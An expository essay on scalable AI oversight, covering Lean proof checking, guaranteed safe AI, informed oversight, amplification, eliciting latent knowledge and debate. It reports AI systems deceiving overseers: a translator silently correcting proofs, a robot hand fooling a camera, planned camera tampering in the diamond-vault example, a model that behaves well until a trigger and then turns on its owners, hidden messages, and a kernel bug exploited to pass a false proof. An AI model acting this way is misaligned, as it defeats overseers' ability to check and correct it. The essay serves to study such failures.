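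A correct statement with a correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the right factors without mentioning the correction and returned a valid proof.

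Bastounis and colleagues found another kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate can't rely on the Lean code to verify it.

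Translating a proof into Lean can hide its errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean so that it can comment on them. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often a student's small error kept the Lean version from compiling, and the translator corrected the error to make it compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A judge who relies on such a translator may therefore miss errors in the original proof.

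### Axioms, bugs and better kernels

A proof may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, and an author can add more. A dishonest author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. This trick is easy to detect because Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including the stand-in that marks a missing proof. An extra axiom can be legitimate, such as when it states a known result that is too hard to formalize. But Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, reckoned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

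The Lean Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a stricter procedure for them. A person writes the statement to be proved in a separate file that the AI system cannot alter. A program called comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sealed environment, checks it with Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves that statement. Users must still trust the person who wrote the statement, the sealed environment, comparator, Lean's logic and the kernel.

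On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, that Lean's kernel accepted although it was invalid. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Nanoda, a second checker written independently by another programmer, accepted it too. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

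The two checkers had unrelated bugs, but the false proof passed both because an out-of-date version of nanoda accepted the part that the kernel never inspected. Using two checkers with unrelated bugs therefore gives limited protection when someone searches for a proof that exploits both bugs.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, compared the second checker to a spare car that someone tows everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found.

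Lean's developers then proved a checker correct. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, provided that the standard set theory behind the proof is consistent. Bugs may remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, where the same bugs are unlikely to recur.

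On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people who rushed to check the proof turned to the proof checker con-leche. Anthropic's models had written con-leche too. This is a much less serious weakness than it would be with ordinary AI judges, which tend to share mistakes, because Lean's official kernel had checked the proof that con-leche is consistent.

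Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI almost certainly could exploit one, as long as the known kinds of weakness remain.

### Verified software

A program is a mathematical object too, so people can state a theorem about its behaviour on every input and have a kernel check the proof. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but an AI system only has to find a proof for one particular program.

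Proving software correct used to take enormous effort. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that verifying the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, took around 20 person-years. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems translated zlib, a file-compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct, according to de Moura's March talk *Lean* (2026). In April, the makers of the messaging app Signal and two partner organizations announced a project to verify Signal's encryption protocol and the code that implements it. More than 100 million people depend on that code, according to de Moura's April talk, also titled *Lean* (2026).

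"Correct" again means that the program meets a specification. For a compression program, an obvious specification is that unpacking a packed file gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this specification but compresses nothing. Engineers would notice and add a requirement, because they know what they want and can see when they aren't getting it. Other problems lie outside the program. For example, a proof that only the members of a group chat can read its messages does not help someone who adds the wrong person.

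### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches that could extend proof checking to an AI system's actions in the physical world. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

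For the AI system that proposes releasing altered mosquitoes to wipe out the species that carry malaria, the world model would describe how the insects breed, travel and exchange genes. The specification might be that the altered gene has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any other insect species within fifty years. The system would have to supply a proof that its plan meets this limit in the model, and a small checker would accept or reject the proof. The people in charge would not need to follow the reasoning that led to the plan.

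The most common objection is that the proof is about the model, and the mosquitoes are not. Suppose the proof is flawless, but biologists see a 1% chance that the model omits some important way for genes to spread. If the model is wrong, the proof guarantees nothing. The limit on the total risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the certified figure. A better proof would not lower it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that people could at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

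Designers can make the model more cautious by requiring the limit to hold for every plausible rate of gene transfer, not just the best estimate. This makes the guarantee more dependable but leads to more refusals, since fewer plans are safe under every assumption. The guarantee also covers only the uncertainties that somebody thought to include.

Another objection is that nobody can prove much about how a very large neural network works internally. The mosquito example avoids this problem by checking the plan instead of the network that produced it. A network that must act immediately, such as one that steers a car, could run inside a simpler verified program that overrides dangerous commands. Someone would still have to define "dangerous" in terms that a program can apply.

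In 2024 it was also reasonable to doubt that anyone could produce such long proofs. The AI-written proofs of 2026 have largely removed that doubt, but they help much less with the world model and the specification. An AI system could write those too, but people would have to judge them, and nobody seems to have finished reading the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. A model of an ecosystem would be harder to judge, because no proof can show that it matches the ecosystem. Biologists would have to test its predictions, and they would have few chances to do so when a release cannot be undone.

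### Why the kernel cannot judge the specification

A kernel checks a written proof against a written statement. It cannot check whether a specification captures what people value, because nobody has written that down. Someone could try to do so in a second, fuller specification, and a kernel could then check a proof that the first guarantees the second. But people would still have to ask whether the second specification, or a third, captures what they value. At some point a person has to read a specification and decide that it is right.

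Mathematicians are fairly good at judging whether a formal definition matches the intended concept. They usually share a clear idea of what a term should mean, and they can test a definition on familiar cases. If a definition of "prime number" includes 4, everyone agrees that the definition is wrong. People could test a safety specification in a similar way, by checking that it rules out a list of known disasters and allows a list of ordinary, harmless actions.

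Such tests cover only the listed cases, though, and a capable system may search far beyond them. The mosquito specification protects "any other insect" for fifty years, so it would allow a plan under which the gene spreads to spiders, which are not insects, or to bees in year 51. If harmful plans meet the specification, the more the system searches, the more likely it is to find one, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof that the plan meets the specification.

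People also disagree about whether anyone may exterminate a species, so there may be no single intention for the specification to capture. A government could choose a rule, and a checker could then certify that a plan obeys it, but no proof would show that the government chose the right rule.

The people who write a specification can forbid only the harms they have thought of. The system may have worked out that the gene could reach spiders when the biologists have not, and if the specification doesn't mention spiders, the system's proof doesn't have to mention them either.

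## Christiano's requirement that the overseer know what the system knows

An overseer who checks only what the system submits can miss whatever the system leaves out. To prevent this, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, has proposed that the overseer should know everything the system knows that bears on whether its proposal is good. An overseer who knew this much would no longer be weaker than the system in judging that proposal. It is an open question whether a person could achieve this, even with a great deal of help.

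### The copied novel

An overseer can be more capable than an AI system and still fail to meet this requirement. Suppose an overseer rewards a system for writing original novels, and the system, which has read millions of books, copies an obscure one. The overseer may write and reason better than the system, but has never read that book and can't check every manuscript against millions of others. If an original novel of this quality is worth 10 and a copy is worth 0, an overseer who sees a 5% chance of copying gives the copy a reward of 9.5. The system's own, clumsier work gets 6, so training teaches the system to copy.

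Christiano described this in 2016 as the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of a system that fills in part of a Sudoku with many solutions. An overseer who can solve the puzzle may still not see whether this part fits any solution, but the system can prove that it does by showing the rest. A harder task is to reward a system for drawing cats with no messages hidden in the pictures. An overseer who can't detect the messages has to give all the pictures the same score. The system could prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. A comment on the article points out that the overseer therefore needs a way to get evidence against a picture from the system that drew it. But rewarding the system for such evidence may lead it to choose actions that give it more to reveal.

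Wei Dai, another researcher, doubted that the overseer needs to know so much. He asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it can't follow, or make the system explain itself. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who refused them all would give up much of what the system can do, and less careful projects would pull ahead. Asking for explanations rewards the system for being convincing, and a capable system could search for harmful plans with ordinary-sounding explanations. It is also unclear what "accept only what you understand" means, since every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it doesn't.

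Dai also pointed out that people run the same risk without any AI system. Someone with a faulty intrusion detector might try several defences and keep the one that stops the alarms, even though it works only by keeping the detector from sensing intruders. Christiano accepted that anyone who judges actions by how well similar ones have worked faces this risk, but he thought this kind of reasoning was too useful to give up.

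### Trusting the overseer over the system

In 2019 Christiano tried to define what the overseer needs and called it universality. An overseer is universal with respect to a system if we would trust the overseer's beliefs over any beliefs someone could reasonably ascribe to the system.

We can ask the overseer what it believes, but the system may not answer honestly, so *Towards formalizing universality* allows many ways of inferring the system's beliefs. For example, we could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a certain line is good for Black. Or we could assume that it is trying to play like a person, and infer what it believes about people. The overseer has to do at least as well as every set of beliefs inferred in this way. The definition excludes only interpretations that do the difficult computation themselves instead of relying on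 the system's. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it gives the right answer.

The overseer can't be more accurate than the system on every question, because a lucky guess sometimes beats a careful estimate. Christiano therefore defines trust from the point of view of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectation, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the one ascribed to the system. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

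E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

Suppose the overseer puts the chance that the mosquito gene will spread at 2%, while the system's internal beliefs imply 60%. The overseer is universal only if an observer who learns both figures would still settle on 2%.

The argument that a universal overseer gives the system the right incentives is short:

1. The overseer gives each action a the reward r = E₁[U(a)], where U(a) is how good the action really is.
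2. The system picks a₁ over a₂ because a₁ earns the higher reward, so the overseer expects a₁ to be better.
3. By universality, our own expectation matches the overseer's, even after we learn what the system believes.
4. So we too must expect a₁ to be better than a₂.

The third step fails for the copied novel. If we learned that the system knew which book it was copying, we would lower our estimate from 9.5 to 0, but the overseer's estimate would not change. A universal overseer would know about the book, give the copy 0 and reward the clumsier but original novel.

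The argument also assumes that the system will keep choosing whatever the overseer would reward most, even in situations unlike its training. A system might behave well until it learns that someone has factored a particular very large number, and then turn against its owners. The overseer could know everything the system knows today and still miss this, because the system may not yet have any belief about what it will do.

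If an overseer is universal, we have no reason to expect the system to outwit it, though the overseer can still be wrong. For example, if the system designs a computer with a working back door, a universal overseer knows about the back door. The system could still succeed by luck, if it relied on an assumption that the overseer had good reason to think silly and the assumption turned out to be true. Christiano considers this enough, because worries about AI rest on arguments that something will go wrong, and universality would answer those arguments.

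The guarantee also depends on who the observer is. Engineers at Google might trust an overseer that their users don't. A commenter on the post asked about an observer who has just thought of a random number. No overseer could know it, so the equation fails. Christiano agreed that the overseer would have to know every particular fact the observer knows, and hoped for a better definition. A final judge who regards an overseer as universal would adopt its estimate of how good each proposal is, and so could keep the veto but would never have a reason to use it against the overseer's advice.

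### A tree of assistants

Christiano's candidate for a universal overseer starts with an ordinary person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answers Hugh would give if he had such a machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose Hugh is asked whether the mosquito gene could reach other species. He might ask one copy which insects mate with the mosquito, another whether a virus could carry the gene, and a third what happened in earlier releases. Each copy splits its question again, so nobody in the tree has to understand the whole answer. If everyone asks ten questions and there are five levels below Hugh, the tree contains 111,111 people. At an hour each, that is about 55 years of full-time work.

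No one can hire 111,111 copies of Hugh, but iterated amplification might train a model to imitate them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version called imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with the help of a model M. The combination of person and model is called Amp(M). Training teaches M to imitate Amp(M), the person gets the improved model as an assistant, and the process repeats. If the imitation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree. The first round would reproduce Hugh alone, the second Hugh with ten assistants, and the sixth all 111,111 people.

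In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on algorithmic problems. The model learned complex behaviour efficiently from combined solutions to easier subproblems, without any external reward. The result is encouraging, but a question such as whether it is permissible to exterminate a species might not divide into subproblems as clearly as algorithmic problems tend to.

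An overseer of this kind takes far more resources to run than the system it oversees, so Christiano proposes using it less often. If one evaluation takes ten times the resources of one action, the overseer has to evaluate fewer than a tenth of the actions.

Nobody knows whether such a tree could be universal, and the answer may depend on how the system reasons. Suppose the system learned a rule in training that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The people in the tree can test the rule on the same data and then follow the system's deductions. But suppose the system predicts by simulating every atom in a room with Alice and Bob. The simulation may imply that Alice is angry, but only through the positions of atoms, so the tree has to discover how atoms correspond to moods. Christiano hopes that this is not much harder than finding the simulation was. He worries most about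 methods that work but have no explanation a person could follow. He has the same hopes and doubts about debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge.

The people in the tree are also a weakness. A long, strange message might confuse or manipulate a reader, so Christiano would limit each person to a small set of inputs on which people behave sensibly. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they look at a lot of material at once, and the limited tree would lack that knowledge. It could then be universal only from the point of view of someone who also knows less. Christiano compares this to hearing that you would trust an AI system if you knew little chemistry. He would find that reassuring on the whole, although the system might cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted. A commenter thought it more sensible not to trust a less informed point of view by default.

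### Three checks on the tree

A tree of well-meaning people could still go wrong. In an enormous group, the ideas that spread best may displace the true ones, and some might amount to a plan that no member intended. Christiano proposed a filter in which one tree looks for the best argument that something is wrong with another tree's work, then decides whether the work is unacceptable given that argument. It runs this check three times and goes with the majority. If the faulty part of the tree "knows" why its plan would work, a universal filter also knows it.

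Suppose a tree goes wrong with probability ε, whatever the question, and that a check needs a tree k times as large. Each check then fails with probability of about kε. The majority is wrong only if at least two checks fail, which has a probability of

3(kε)² − 2(kε)³

if the failures are independent. For small kε, this is k²ε² apart from a factor of about three. With ε at one in a million and k at 100, a single check fails once in 10,000 times, but the majority fails only about three times in 100 million. The vote helps only if the tree is already very reliable. With ε at one in 1,000, a check fails 10% of the time and the majority 2.8% of the time, which is 28 times worse than the tree with no filter.

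The calculation depends heavily on the three checks failing independently. Suppose that in the first case a tenth of the failures come from questions on which all three checks fail. The majority then fails about one time in 100,000, ten times as often as the unfiltered tree. Shared failures are likely because the same people, or models that imitate them, carry out all three checks. Christiano treats questions that reliably mislead people as a separate and harder problem.

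### Understanding the training as well

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger (2019) found a gap in the definition. If a system is deceiving its programmers, its internal reasoning contains beliefs that it doesn't state, so an overseer who knows only what it states is not universal. An enormous table that lists the system's output for every input would behave just as deceptively, but it does no reasoning, so there are no hidden beliefs to find.

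An AI system could resemble the table without literally being one, because training can do the difficult reasoning and leave a model that only carries out the results. This could happen when a model learns to imitate a powerful amplified system. Hubinger thinks the definition is easy to repair by counting the beliefs of whatever produced the system. Meeting the repaired definition is harder, because researchers could make every part of a finished model transparent and still not understand the process that trained it.

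One response is to oversee the model throughout its training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* combines amplification with repeated inspections, in which a person and the current model examine the model as it changes. If an inspection finds a problem, the developers can return to the last acceptable version and retrain from there. This relies on training changing the model gradually enough that an earlier version, with a person's help, can always understand the next one. Dai was not convinced, because people sometimes see where a search is heading and jump straight to the end, and future training methods might do so too.

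Christiano requires the overseer to know only the facts that the system knows, not to reverse-engineer the whole system. A linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even if the arithmetic is tedious. An overseer can also rely on an intuition it can't explain if the intuition has a good record. That becomes dangerous when the process behind the intuition has aims of its own, because it might give true answers for years to earn trust and then exploit that trust.

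### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, narrowed the problem to a single question about a diamond that an AI system guards in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The sequences are often too complicated for anyone to follow, and some that produce a good-looking video might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

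In 2017 Dario Amodei and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only seemed to be grasping the ball.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it. They would rather use what the system already knows. To predict that a camera will show a diamond after a theft, the system must in some way represent the tampering. The researchers would therefore add a reporter, a part that has access to the system's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on easy cases in which they are sure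 of the answer.

This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator looks up what the system believes and puts it into human terms. For example, the system might track what is at every point in space, and the translator would find the diamond's position and report "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

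| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only on the third, which people can't label correctly if they can't detect the tampering. Mistakes in the labels also make training favour the human simulator. If people misread and mislabel 50 of 10,000 videos, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950.

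Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, and don't argue that training would usually produce the human simulator. One side proposes methods, and the other tries to describe a situation in which each would fail. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, held a contest for proposals. One honourable mention in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds in which the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn the reward by reacting to some other difference between the worlds, such as the route the robber took.

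The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that looks at how a prediction arises. Normally the system predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If the same prediction arises in an unusual way, someone may be about to tamper with the camera. The overseer could then refuse the plan without having to translate everything the system believes. The overseer might also refuse good plans, since an honest but new way of protecting the diamond could look just as unusual.

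### Reading what a model knows

The easiest evidence to get about what a language model knows is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If that reasoning mentioned the source of the copied novel, the overseer could detect the copying. *Informed oversight* considers showing the system's thoughts to the overseer, but notes that the overseer would have to understand how the system thinks. Reasoning in plain English largely avoids this problem, as long as the text includes the reasoning that matters. But an overseer who bases rewards on the text gives the system a reason to write what overseers like to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

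Researchers can also look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates something, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside a model as it works. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which such probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. Other researchers have trained separate models to describe these numbers in words. *Split Personality Training* trains a second personality within the model to reveal what the model knows, giving this reporter direct access to the model's internal states. The personality is similar to the reporter in the vault, and it is likewise unclear what it would do in cases that no trainer could label.

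*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around the limits of human labels by training a model under overseers of varying quality. The model learns how its behaviour should change as oversight improves. After training, people ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so a model that simulates a slightly better-informed person might do equally well on all the training data.

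Researchers can also test whether a model is hiding an answer or doesn't know it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a technique in which police show suspects the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and uses its internal states to identify which one it recognizes as correct. It doesn't need an honest model for comparison or a set of statements known to be true. Across eight models, its balanced accuracy (the average over the classes of answer) was between 70% and 87%, against 25% for guessing. For questions whose answers the models didn't know, it was between 28% and 40%. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but when researchers had removed that knowledge, it fell to the level seen for unknown answers.

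Models' hidden states may seldom contain much that their answers leave out. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question "mostly not". This is compatible with Dingeto's result if models usually disclose the information they have and withhold it only when instructions or training lead them to. A final judge would need the method most in those cases, and an error rate of 13% to 30% is high for an irreversible decision. That rate could rise further if developers trained a model until the test stopped finding anything.

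The method also requires someone to write down the candidate answers, so it covers only the dangers people have thought of, as a specification does.

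## Debate between two AI systems: what a limited judge can decide in theory

People who can check only for the dangers they have thought of could use a second AI system to look for others. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one system defends the plan to release altered mosquitoes, and the other has worked out that the gene could reach spiders. The second system can win by telling the judge this, even if no biologist thought to ask about spiders.

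Irving and colleagues illustrate a debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One AI system, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind with another statement.

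The judge hears only four of the many statements that could be made about Alaska and Bali. All the possible objections and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose the best statement available, the end of that path shows which answer the whole tree supports. The method therefore depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for any real debate, but they also prove how much a judge could decide if the debaters were perfect.

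### Judging a game without being good at it

A judge might have to decide whether the first player can force a win in Go, on a board of any size with a limit on the number of moves. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. With 100 possible moves at each turn and a limit of 40 turns, there are 10^80 possible games, so nobody could write out the whole strategy for a judge to check.

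A program could still find the answer without much memory, because it can go through the games one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long the program takes. It contains all of NP, since a program can also try every possible certificate in turn.

If both debaters play perfectly, a judge can find out whether the first player can force a win in Go by watching one game. Alice plays first and Bob second, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score. If the first player can force a win, Alice wins.

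Irving and colleagues prove that the same method works for every problem in PSPACE. Let q be the question, let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the debaters' statements, and let H be the judge's verdict. A polynomial-time judge who works alone can answer the questions in P. If one system may offer a certificate, the question becomes whether there is an x₀ that makes H say yes, which covers NP. If a second system may reply, Alice needs an x₀ that makes H say yes whatever x₁ Bob chooses. With polynomially many statements, the question becomes

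∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a judge H that runs in polynomial time.

A debate can reduce a large counting question to one that the judge can check. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are really 25. Alice must then say how many are below 50 and how many are from 50 to 99. Her two figures must add up to 26, but the true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half and gives a figure for each half, and they repeat the process. After at most seven splits, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge has to check only a few additions and the fact that 91 = 7 × 13. For the numbers up to 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30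 of them, a debate takes about 100 splits.

Bob has a much harder job than the judge, because Bob may have to count all the primes in a half to know whether it contains the error. The proof allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computation, but Irving and colleagues do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### One gate in a billion

A judge doesn't even have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of it a judge must read. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Their method, cross-examination, has three steps:

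1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge looks up that gate's output and its two inputs, and decides whether Bob is right.

If every gate's output follows from its inputs, the final answer must be correct. So if Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate is faulty, and Bob can point to it. If Alice has made no mistake, any gate Bob chooses will pass the check.

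The judge has to read at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. For a circuit of a billion gates, Bob needs 30 bits to identify a gate by number. The judge reads those 30 bits, plus one for the gate's output and two for its inputs, or 33 in all. A circuit of a trillion gates would add just ten bits. Debate reduces only the judge's work, because Alice has to write down the output of every gate.

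Cross-examination can also shorten the judge's work. If scoring a debate would take a long computation, Alice writes out that computation and Bob points to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits logarithmic in the length of the input. No method can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. For such a problem with a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits.

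These debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the judge can check a gate perfectly because each gate, such as an AND gate, follows a known rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge would need if some steps were questions about human values.

### When a step needs a person's judgement

Nobody can write human judgement, such as a court's reading of a contract, as a circuit, so theorists treat it as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. This rules out some well-known methods by which a single untrusted system can convince a weak judge, because those methods need the exact program behind the computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that two competing systems can convince a weak judge without that program.

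Their method also removes the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power. If a computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer stays constant however long the computation is. In the simplest version, Alice drafts a contract and writes out the full argument that each passage is right. Bob points to one step, and a person judges only that step.

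*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* supports such a check with a historical example. Robert Moses, who never held elected office, drafted laws for New York State in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for these laws did not realize how much power they were giving him. A second drafter of equal skill, rewarded for finding such phrases, could have pointed them out to the legislators.

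People don't always agree, so the full version of the method works with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because it has a clear flaw. Alice must estimate what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob objects, a group of people look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

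A dishonest debater can also exploit chance events. In a simulation of the mosquito release, Alice could choose each gust of wind so that every step is plausible but the whole sequence is extremely improbable. To prevent this, Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to settle the chance event. Neither debater can control the result as long as the other's number is random.

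The method needs more human answers when small changes in those answers can have a larger effect on the conclusion. If a shift of one percentage point in the answers can move the probability of the final result by up to K points, the number of answers needed grows with K². The method stops reducing the number of human answers once K reaches about the square root of T, the number of steps in the computation. For a computation of a million steps, this happens when K is about 1,000.

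A more serious limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. An AI system may reach its answer by shortcuts that no person would recognize. If its reasoning has a million steps, and each takes another million to justify to a person, the complete argument has a trillion. Alice could instead write out only the original million steps, let Bob choose one, and justify only that one. This would take two million steps, but Bob would have to know which step is false.

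### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice says that x is prime. Bob can run a quick test showing that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

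So Bob guesses an interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge can easily check whether that number divides x. It almost certainly doesn't, so Alice wins, even though both debaters knew from the start that she was wrong.

An obfuscated argument is a false argument built so that no one involved can efficiently find its faulty step. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that such arguments arose naturally in her experiments with debate.

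A dishonest Bob can say that there must be a mistake somewhere in any long argument, even a correct one, so a judge who always believes him will reject every long argument. But if the judge always requires Bob to find the mistake, the judge will accept obfuscated arguments.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because Alice must write out every step. An honest Bob can then check them all, as long as the complete argument is short enough for the debaters to produce. The two later methods are meant to avoid the problem while keeping the shorter debates.

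### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false step. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger.

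Suppose one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor of x and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice probably picks a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. Alice can exploit the uncertainty only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

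A truthful Alice must still be able to win when Bob is wrong. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, Bob must doubt some of the subclaims that support it, or the estimates will be inconsistent. But if a claim needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, Bob can reject it by saying that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which makes each 99% likely to be true. Bob is then certain that a true claim is false, even though each estimate for a subclaim is wrong by only one percentage point.

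The method therefore works for truthful systems only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has a ρ of 100. An argument whose conclusion holds even if many subclaims are false has a much lower ρ. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

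An unstable argument usually loses even if it is true. An honest Bob can on average beat a false argument, whether or not it is stable, so arguments must be stable for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe. The method gives up some completeness to remain sound.

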